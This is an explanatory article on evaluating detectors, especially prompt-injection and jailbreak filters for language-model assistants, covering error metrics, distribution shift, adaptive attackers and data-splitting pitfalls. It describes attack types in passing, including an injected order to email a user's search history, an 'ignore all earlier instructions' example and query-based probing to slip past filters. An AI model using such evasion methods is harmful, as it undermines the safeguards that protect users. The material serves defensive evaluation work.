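# Evaluating classifiers under distribution shift and adaptive adversaries with multiple evaluation modes

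## Detectors, distribution shift and adaptive adversaries

A detector is a classifier that picks out unwanted inputs or behaviour, such as spam, malware, machine-written text or prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. It gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A test on stored examples only partly shows how well a detector will work in use, because the data it meets there rarely match the data its makers had. Topics, formats and users change, and so do attackers, who have reason to choose the inputs the detector handles worst. Researchers therefore use several kinds of test, and the same detector can pass one and fail another.

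### From a prompt to a decision

A company might run a customer-service assistant on a large language model, let it read emails and look up orders, and put a filter in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such filters, says that the filter typically receives a single string of text, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and either blocks the string or forwards it unaltered.

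*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of malicious strings: plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (which use role-play or another framing to bypass the model's safety training), prompt injections (which hijack the model's instructions, often from inside a document it is processing) and attempts to extract hidden system information. In one injection from Fomin's data, a product lookup returns a request to email the user's search history to a stranger instead of the description of a laptop.

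The filter turns a string x into a score s(x). The score may come from word counts, from a small neural network trained for the job, or from the language model's own internal activations. The company picks a threshold τ, usually so that only a small share of some benign sample scores above it, and the filter blocks x when s(x) > τ. Here are ten invented prompts, in order of score:

| Score | Prompt | True label |
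|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | An order to ignore all earlier instructions | malicious |
| 0.91 | A role-play built to extract a weapon recipe | malicious |
| 0.84 | A student's question about how prompt injection works | benign |
| 0.76 | A demand for the assistant's hidden instructions | malicious |
| 0.58 | A request to play a strict job interviewer | benign |
| 0.41 | A product description with a buried order to forward emails | malicious |
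| 0.33 | A bug report with pasted code | benign |
| 0.22 | A complaint letter to be made more polite | benign |
| 0.12 | A question about a late parcel | benign |
| 0.05 | A thank-you note to translate | benign |

With τ = 0.5, the filter blocks five prompts, three of them malicious. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious inputs that the filter flags, is 3/4. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of benign inputs that it flags, is 2/6. Accuracy, the share of all ten prompts that it classifies correctly, is 7/10.

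Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the filter catch the product description too, which raises the TPR to 1 and leaves the FPR at 2/6. At 0.9, the TPR is 2/4 and the FPR is 0. Accuracy is 8/10 at both thresholds, although the lower one stops every attack but blocks a third of the honest users, while the higher one blocks no honest users but lets half the attacks through. Each pair of TPR and FPR is an operating point, and choosing the threshold means choosing among these points.

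AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The malicious prompt scores higher in 21 of them (the student's question outscores two attacks and the interviewer's prompt outscores one), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.875, but a filter with τ = 0.5 then blocks nothing.

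A detector can miss attacks because it ranks them below benign prompts, or because it ranks them above most benign prompts but still below its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several jailbreak detectors on Llama-3 against one attack family, a group of attacks made by the same method. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090, which means the attacks nearly always scored below benign prompts, and no threshold can fix that. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but flagged only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. It ranked the attacks well above most benign prompts, but almost never above the highest-scoring few per cent, where the threshold lay.

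The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A missed attack reaches the model, while a false alarm blocks an honest user's request. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that even a modest FPR can make a filter unusable, because benign prompts often dominate real traffic. Most of the prompts the filter flags may then be benign. A high TPR also does not measure how many harms the filter prevents. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the filter forwards it, regardless of how the model responds. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm.

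### Three ways the data can change

A detector takes an input X and predicts its label Y, where Y = 1 means malicious. It is trained on data from a source distribution Pₛ(X, Y) and then applied to data from a target distribution Pₜ(X, Y). Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also defines it. A joint distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and each standard kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

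*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. The correct label for any given text doesn't change, but the mix of texts does. For example, the company's filter might be trained on chat messages and then used on source code and contracts. Either error rate can rise. In Shire and Kim's tests, a small neural filter caught nearly every attack elsewhere but only 43.5% of those set in code. A filter based on word counts kept catching attacks in legal text but also flagged 25.2% of the benign legal prompts.

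*Label shift* is a change in prevalence, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. Attacks become more or less common but look the same as before. Some label shift is almost certain between a benchmark and real use, because attacks make up a large share of benchmark data: 47% of Fomin's 105,000 prompts are malicious. Pure label shift doesn't change the TPR, P(s(X) > τ | Y = 1), because the TPR depends only on what malicious inputs look like. The FPR doesn't change either, because it depends only on what benign inputs look like. Accuracy does change, since with prevalence π it equals π·TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR). In the table, where π is 0.4, the thresholds 0.4 and 0.9 both give 80% accuracy. At a prevalence of 1%, they would give 67% and 99.5%.

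*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and label. "Forward the last ten orders to this address" is an ordinary request when an employee types it and an attack when it appears in a web page. If the company starts sending web pages through the filter, the label for the same string changes. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, trace concept shift to missing variables and confounding, and here the missing variable is the origin of the text. A filter that receives only the string cannot be right in both settings. Definitions can also change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example, and says that after an abrupt change of this kind, one is unlikely to do much better than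 collecting new labels and retraining.

Terminology varies between papers. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift among the names for label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses "concept shift" only for cases where P(X) or P(Y) stays the same, which is narrower than the sense given above. The kinds of shift also overlap. If every text has exactly one correct label, a drop in the number of attacks changes both P(Y) and P(X) but leaves P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) the same, so it counts as both label shift and covariate shift. A new attack family is covariate shift if a careful judge would always have called those texts malicious, but it is not label shift, because it changes what malicious inputs look like.

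No detector can withstand every possible distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but all the labels are flipped. A detector that sees only the inputs cannot respond to this change. A claim that a detector is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless the shift is specified.

### When an adversary picks the change

Unlike natural shift, an adversary changes the data in response to the detector. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) notes that methods for drifting data let the data change over time but do not account for changes that depend on the classifier. In its spam example, early filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filters' makers caught up, and the spammers found new tricks.

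Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game. The adversary replaces each malicious input x with an altered version A(x) but cannot alter benign inputs. Each alteration carries some loss for the adversary, who therefore chooses the change that gets x past the classifier with the smallest loss, and makes it only if that loss is below the gain from getting through. For example, a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. To get the demand for hidden instructions past the company's filter at τ = 0.5, the adversary has to lower its score by 0.26 and keep it effective on the model.

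If the threshold is fixed, this kind of adversary lowers the TPR but doesn't change the FPR, so a company that monitors only false alarms will not notice the attack. Because A depends on the detector, two detectors under attack face different target data, and a fixed set of attacks, however large, cannot represent both.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the failures an adversary would find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. Someone searching for that failure may find it quickly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore does not treat robustness to random corruption as evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

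Attackers differ in what they know about the detector and in how often they can try.

In a *static attack*, the attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets no feedback from it. Shire and Kim draw their attacks from a fixed mix of six strategies, and Tehabsim and colleagues use published jailbreak prompts unchanged.

A *transferred attack* is one that the attacker developed on a different model from the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: train a substitute model, craft attacks with full access to it, then send them to the real target. The attacker may not need to query the real detector beforehand, though some versions do so to train the substitute. Researchers used roughly this method to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

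*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence. The amount of knowledge varies. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the responses to queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attackers who see the detector's score can change an input step by step to lower it, while those who see only "blocked" or "forwarded" have to explore the decision boundary by trial and error. Even then, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A company that answers every blocked prompt with an instant refusal and never locks anyone out lets attackers see each decision and keep trying. Evasion can also be simple.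 NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector whose real-life attackers just cropped, masked or blurred their images.

Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and describe an evaluation limited to such attacks as "of very limited utility". They want evaluators to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, apart from a small secret that the defender can easily replace. That seems right for a claim of security. But failing a non-adaptive test is still informative, since an attacker who can also adapt is unlikely to do worse. Tehabsim and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they leave out adaptive attackers and test whether the weaknesses appear without them.

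### Evaluation modes

Yu and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the target data is labelled, unlabelled or unavailable. Evaluations of detectors need a finer description because both the defender and the adversary can act. An evaluation mode is a test that specifies which data it uses, what the defender may change beforehand, and what the adversary may do.

| Evaluation mode | Data | What the defender may change | What the adversary may do |
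|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution test | Unseen examples from the training sources | Nothing after training and threshold-setting on source data | Static attacks |
| Frozen transfer | Examples from a target outside the training sources | Nothing | Static attacks |
| Few-shot recalibration | The same target, minus the k examples used for adjustment | The threshold, the scaling of the score or part of the model, using those k examples | Static attacks |
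| Test over time | Examples that appeared after the training data | Nothing, or updates with data available by that date | Whatever real attackers did in the period |
| Adaptive-adversary test | Attacks made against this detector, plus benign inputs | Nothing once the attack begins, unless the test runs in rounds | Adjust attacks to the detector, within stated knowledge and number of tries |

The evaluation also includes a within-target control, which is the same kind of detector trained on ample target data. It shows how well a detector can be expected to perform on the target, and so whether a poor result comes from the shift or from the target being hard in itself.

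Comparing evaluation modes is most useful when they differ in only one respect. Fomin changed the data. Classifiers with an AUROC of 0.996 on familiar datasets fell to 0.912 on datasets left out of training, which raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4 to 88 in a thousand. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) held the target fixed and changed what the defender may do, comparing a threshold frozen on source data with one re-tuned on the target's own benign inputs, both at a 1% FPR. For ProtectAI's widely used detector, re-tuning failed on attacks hidden in documents. The benign documents scored so high that the threshold had to rise to 1.0, where the detector missed more than 98% of the attacks. The failure therefore came from the detector's scores, but a test with only the frozen threshold could not have ruled out a badly placed threshold as the cause.

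Evaluators have to settle the rules of an evaluation before the test begins. Shire and Kim use validation data to choose thresholds for the filters they train, then keep those thresholds fixed for every later test set. If they had chosen each threshold after seeing the target results, they would have been reporting recalibrated results as frozen transfer. *Obfuscated Gradients* also requires a new attack if the defender changes the detector after an adaptive test, and that attack must account for the change.

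## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure, so it doesn't show how many of each a filter produces. Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant compares two filters on a test set in which half the prompts are malicious. Filter A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, so it classifies 90% of the attacks and 90% of the benign prompts correctly. Filter B has a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.01, so it classifies 81% of the attacks and 99% of the benign prompts correctly. Both have an accuracy of 0.90, but B misses nearly twice as many attacks as A and raises a tenth as many false alarms.

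### When attacks are rare

That proportion matters more when few prompts are attacks. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious. Out of N prompts, πN are malicious, and the filter flags TPR·πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags FPR·(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

If the assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day and 1% of them are attacks, Filter A flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 benign prompts. Its precision is therefore 90/1,080, or about 0.08. Filter B flags 81 attacks and 99 benign prompts, so its precision is 81/180, or 0.45.

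| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of a filter that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

At 1% prevalence, B is more accurate than A, but a filter that flags nothing is more accurate than either. The formula also shows that at least half of the flags are correct at this prevalence only if the FPR is at most 1/99 of the TPR. B's FPR is 1/81 of its TPR, which is slightly too high.

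Benchmarks rarely have such low prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that score the recorded tool calls of AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied that share. At those two prevalences, Filter A would have a precision of 0.63 and 0.98, so precision figures from two benchmarks are comparable only after conversion to the same prevalence. The conversion is simple as long as TPR and FPR stay the same, which they do under pure label shift. In the paper's own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks.

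### Averages over attack families

An average TPR can hide a family of attacks that a filter often misses. Suppose one filter catches 90% of the attacks in each of five families, while another catches every attack in four families and half of those in the fifth. Both have an average TPR of 0.90, and they stop equally many attacks if attackers keep using the five families in equal numbers. But an attacker who finds out which family gets through most often, and uses it, will get through on 10% of attempts against the first filter and 50% against the second.

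Real detectors can be much more uneven than that. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on twelve attack families with four language models, at thresholds meant to allow 5% false positives. The average TPR was between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the language model, but the TPR for individual families ranged from 0.002 to 1.000. On Mistral, MTK flagged every prompt from SAA, an attack that appends an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, but only 10.8% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates. On Llama-3, it missed nearly all the SAA prompts but flagged 95.6% of the AutoDAN ones.

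The average also depends on how the evaluator divides attacks into families. Tehabsim and colleagues count persuasive paraphrases as three families, one for each language model that wrote them, so this one technique makes up a quarter of their average. An evaluator who merged the three would get a different number from the same detector and prompts.

Reporting every family separately solves this but makes the figures noisier. One of the three paraphrase families has only 19 prompts. MTK flagged 13 of them on Llama-3, and a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 46% to 85%. The worst of twelve such figures will look bad partly by chance.

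### ROC curves that cross

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also loses information, because detectors that make different errors can have the same AUROC. One detector might score 80% of attacks above every benign input and the other 20% as if they were benign. Its AUROC, the probability that a random attack outscores a random benign input, is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A second detector might score 80% of benign inputs below every attack and the other 20% as if they were attacks. Its AUROC is also 0.90, by the same calculation.

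Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first detector's ROC curve is TPR = 0.8 + 0.2·FPR. The second's is TPR = 5·FPR until the FPR reaches 0.2, and 1 from there on. The first catches more attacks at FPRs below 1/6, and the second catches more above that. At an FPR of 1%, the first catches 80.2% of attacks and the second catches 5%. At an FPR of 20%, the first catches 84% and the second catches all of them. A company that cannot tolerate many false alarms needs the first, and a company that cannot tolerate any missed attacks needs the second, but neither can choose between them by AUROC.

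Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, warned that AUROC can mislead when curves cross, but his deeper objection was to how it weighs false alarms against misses. AUROC is equivalent to an average over thresholds, and every threshold implies a judgment of how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The weights in this average come from the detector's own scores, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, so AUROC evaluates two detectors with different score distributions under different mixtures of these judgments. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls AUROC "incoherent" for this reason, at least where each decision depends only on one input's score and the threshold. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated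 Classification Performance*, replied with an interpretation that they consider free of the problem. The dispute is about what AUROC averages over, and does not change the tie at 0.90 between the two imaginary detectors.

Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when positive cases are rare (recall is another name for TPR). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measure is not generally better and can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. For the company's filter, that could mean rewarding progress on a channel with many attacks over progress on a channel with few.

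### The case for a low false-positive rate

Another option is to fix the FPR at a low value and compare TPRs there. The best-known argument for this comes from privacy research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker uses a detector that scores each record and flags the high-scoring ones as members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first reliably exposes some people, while the second is practically useless. AUROC is no better a guide, because more than half of it comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where a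 positive guess is of little use to the attacker.

Carlini and colleagues then re-tested earlier attacks on image classifiers. The simplest treats a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it was 59.4% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.0%. A more selective attack was only 53.5% accurate but had a TPR of 2.2%, so the two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders. Part of the reason is that low loss is poor evidence of membership. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the simple attack was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which were all non-members, but that does little to help an attacker identify members.

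*LeakBoost* (2026), a later work on membership inference, describes TPR at a low FPR as the convention in the field. The same metric suits the company's filter, though for a slightly different reason. A privacy attacker can be satisfied with a few certain hits, but the company wants to catch most attacks and needs a low FPR because most of its prompts are benign. How low the FPR must be depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of prompts are attacks, a filter with an FPR of 5% has a precision of only 17%, even if it catches every attack.

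A low FPR is hard to measure, however. If the target is 0.1% and the evaluator has 1,000 benign prompts, only about one of them should score above the threshold, so one or two unusual prompts determine the threshold. A filter that raises no false alarms on n benign prompts could still have a true FPR as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

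The TPR can also change sharply near the chosen point. On Llama-2, MTK flagged 11.4% of SAA prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts, so the two points differ by only eleven false alarms. Reporting only one of them would make the detector look either hopeless or perfect against SAA. *LeakBoost* also reports the area under the low-FPR part of the ROC curve as a more stable measure. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full curve with logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR region visible.

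Some detectors cannot reach a low FPR. In one experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. An attack that flags records with low loss cannot separate these tied records, so the lowest FPR at which it could flag anything was around 33%. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% is therefore undefined unless the evaluator breaks the ties at random.

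A low FPR is sometimes the wrong goal. If a flag only sends a prompt to a slower, more careful check, the company may accept an FPR of 20% to miss fewer attacks. It should then choose the second of the two detectors with crossing curves, even though that detector performs badly at an FPR of 1%.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

The problems so far have been in how to summarise the TPR and FPR, which were themselves reliable. But two detectors can match on all of these measures in an in-distribution test and still perform differently on other data.

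In the standard account of this problem, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Suppose nearly all the attacks in the company's training data contain an order to ignore earlier instructions and are also written in capital letters. One training run may produce a filter that depends mostly on the wording, and another may produce one that depends mostly on the capitals. Both filters get the same score because the two cues also occur together in the held-out data. If an attacker then writes the order in lower case, the second filter is more likely to miss it than the first.

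To look for this effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the initial weights. They tested the models on ordinary held-out data and on stress tests, datasets built to probe one weakness. Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers scored 75.9% on the ImageNet test, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, MNLI. The rank correlation between these scores and those on HANS, a stress test in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, was 0.07, so picking the best model on MNLI was almost no help in finding one that does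 well on HANS.

These experiments are from 2020, and the models are small by current standards. Later work has confirmed the main pattern but changed our understanding of what happens on familiar data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 points. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage had been luck with particular images.

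Jordan also showed that the variance in measured accuracy between training runs is about e/(2n) for a two-class classifier with an average error rate e and a test set of n examples. This holds if the true accuracies are nearly equal and the runs, taken together, are well calibrated. For a filter that makes errors on 10% of a 1,000-prompt test set, the standard deviation would be about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between two retrained versions is no reason to prefer the higher-scoring one.

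After removing this noise, Jordan estimated how much true accuracy varies between runs. For 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on images like those in training and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set. Among 50 such runs, the best and worst would typically differ by more than a point in true accuracy on the sketches. D'Amour and colleagues found a larger effect in the same direction on pixelated images. Jordan could not explain why variance grows under shift. Seeds can also matter on familiar data. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a small dataset, true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points, ten times that of the smaller version.

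Test accuracy can still help predict performance elsewhere despite underspecification. Abbasi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on new distributions was often almost linearly related to accuracy on the old one, and later work in which the relation was reversed. A filter with 95% accuracy may well transfer better than one with 70%. The experiments with seeds compare filters that are already tied on test accuracy, so it cannot show which of them will transfer better.

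If a developer trains many versions of a classifier and keeps the one that does best on a stress test, that version needs another test on fresh data, where it may not do as well. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares versions trained from different random seeds. It measures their certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any small change that would alter the model's answer. For classifiers of handwritten digits, versions that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for classifiers of frost on Mars, the correlation between results on the two test sets fell as low as 31.1%.

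Even without distribution shift, two detectors with equal accuracy can get different inputs wrong. Two filters with 90% accuracy may make the same errors, or they may disagree on up to 20% of prompts. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) studies this with toxic speech classifiers fine-tuned many times with different seeds, and measures how often pairs disagree. If one version removes a user's post and another allows it, the user has reason to call the decision arbitrary. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in language models, where changing the pretraining seed noticeably changed which jailbreak prompts got past the model's safety training.

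Disagreement can also help evaluators decide what to test next. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the search for the smallest stress test that separates two models which fit the data equally well. For the company's two filters, that test might be a single attack rewritten in lower case.

### When one figure is enough

A single figure lets a team rank forty candidate filters, which forty ROC curves don't do on their own. A shared figure also lets researchers compare a new detector with older ones without repeating every experiment. And if a company knows its data and its costs, one well-chosen figure is enough to make the decision.

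Flores and colleagues make this precise. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed attack, on a scale where the two add up to 1. The expected cost per prompt is

R = c·(1 − π)·FPR + (1 − c)·π·(1 − TPR)

When c = 1/2, accuracy equals 1 − 2R, so the most accurate filter also has the lowest R, provided that prevalence is the same in the test as in use. Flores and colleagues think these conditions rarely hold, yet when they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, they found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

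R is still a single number when the costs change. At 1% prevalence, Filter A catches 9 more attacks per 10,000 prompts than Filter B but blocks 891 more benign prompts, so A is the better choice only if a missed attack costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. A company that puts the ratio at 20 should choose B, and one that puts it at 1,000 should choose A. At 50% prevalence the break-even ratio is 1, so the two filters have the same accuracy, which weights both errors equally.

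If analysts review a set number of the highest-scoring prompts each day, only the ranking matters, and Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC when that number is uncertain or varies. If the company decides on each prompt separately but does not know c exactly, it can average R over the plausible values. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), averages R over every c from 0 to 1, assuming the best threshold for each. Flores and colleagues also derive a version limited to a chosen range, such as 5% to 20%, which excludes implausible values.

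The costs are usually easier to know than the error rates. R is only as accurate as the TPR and FPR used to calculate it, and those come from test data. Two underspecified filters can have the same R on the test set but different costs in use. An adversary can also change the mix of attacks after the company has made its choice. If the two filters with an average TPR of 0.90 over five families also have equal FPRs, they have the same expected cost while attackers use all five families equally. Once every attacker has moved to the family where the uneven filter misses half the attacks, that filter lets through five times as many attacks as before.

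## Testing on data from the training sources

The TPR and FPR in such a cost calculation usually come from an in-distribution test. If the training sources are K datasets with distributions P₁ to P_K, and dataset i supplies a share wᵢ of the examples, the test estimates performance on fresh draws from the mixture

Pₛ = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K·P_K

Testing on data from the training sources gives a company the estimate it needs if that data is a labelled random sample of its own traffic and the traffic stays the same. But a company rarely has thousands of labelled attacks of its own, so makers of prompt filters usually pool public datasets, and the pool is not a sample of any real assistant's traffic.

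### What each split removes

In a random split, the evaluator shuffles the examples and sets aside, say, a fifth of them for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the evaluator randomly divides the examples into k equal folds, trains k detectors, each on all but one fold, and tests each detector on the fold left out of its training. The average score then doesn't depend on a single test set that may be easy by chance.

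That average describes the training method better than it describes the one detector the company will install. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

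Both designs still let training and test examples share an author, a template or a source. A group split puts each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

| Examples that stay together | What can no longer inflate the score | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split or k-fold) | Training on the test example itself | Everything in the rows below |
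| All by one author | The author's habits of style | Topics, formats and sources |
| All built on one task or document | Wording that recurs in several versions | The program that generated them |
| All near-copies of one text | Lightly edited duplicates | Paraphrases and translations |
| All from one attack family | Marks peculiar to that method | The set-up that recorded the data |
| All from one period | Knowledge of later attacks | Long-lived templates and sources |
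| All from one dataset | That dataset's format, topics and labelling habits | Other datasets made in the same way |

Suppose the company builds 1,000 attacks by pasting each of 50 malicious instructions into each of 20 emails. After a random split, almost every test attack has an instruction and an email that also occur in training, though never together. If the evaluator holds out 10 instructions, the test attacks have new instructions but the same emails as in training. To make both new, the evaluator has to hold out emails too. With 4 emails held out, the evaluator tests on the 40 attacks that combine a held-out instruction with a held-out email, trains on the 640 that contain neither, and discards the other 320.

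Splitting a benchmark by the wrong property can leave the test half almost as easy for a classifier as data it trained on. BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in the public training data of PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector. They contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of the attacks from both halves combined and 95.1% of those from the unseen test half. Liu attributes the small drop to what the two halves share: one generator produced both, and the benchmark hides both in similar emails, tables and code. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks.

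An evaluator can estimate how much near-copies inflate a score by running the test twice. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe using one set of folds that ignores duplicates and another that keeps near-copies in the same fold. The difference in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, estimates the inflation. Both sets of folds have to preserve the share of malicious prompts. An earlier version of their test did not, so its difference combined the effects of duplication and class imbalance. The method also misses paraphrases because it compares short runs of characters.

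Even a demanding group split can leave the training and test data closely linked. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent and held out one group of related attacks at a time, together with benign sessions from the same hosts. One detector, TabPFN, had an AUROC of 0.874 on the unseen attacks. Its AUROC was 0.662 (standard error 0.172) on sessions from a different agent program with familiar kinds of attack. King and colleagues traced the drop to one feature, a count of file paths in the temporary folder. The original program wrote files there in every session, while the new one wrote none in 57% of its sessions. No split of the original recordings could have revealed this problem, because they all came from one program.

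### When the dataset gives away the label

The link between training and test is most misleading when a dataset is all malicious or all benign, because recognising the dataset is then enough to predict the label. Suppose the company pools four datasets of 1,000 prompts each:

| Dataset | Label of every prompt | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks | malicious | Emails with a subject line |
| Office mail | benign | Emails with a signature |
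| Forum jailbreaks | malicious | Chats in long paragraphs |
| Customer chats | benign | Chats in short lines |

A filter could match each prompt to the dataset it most resembles and return that dataset's label. It would classify every prompt correctly in a random split. If the evaluator left the contest attacks out of training, the filter would match them to office mail and forward them all. If the evaluator left out the office mail instead, the filter would block every office email. It would misclassify the chats in the same way, so its accuracy on held-out datasets would be 0%. Another filter might look for orders addressed to the assistant and classify 90% of prompts correctly whatever their source, but it would rank second in the random split.

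Medical researchers ran into this problem with COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. Several teams had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way and found that the models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. When they swapped the small left-or-right markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the markers. A shortcut is a cue, like these markers, that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task.

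How people assemble a dataset affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

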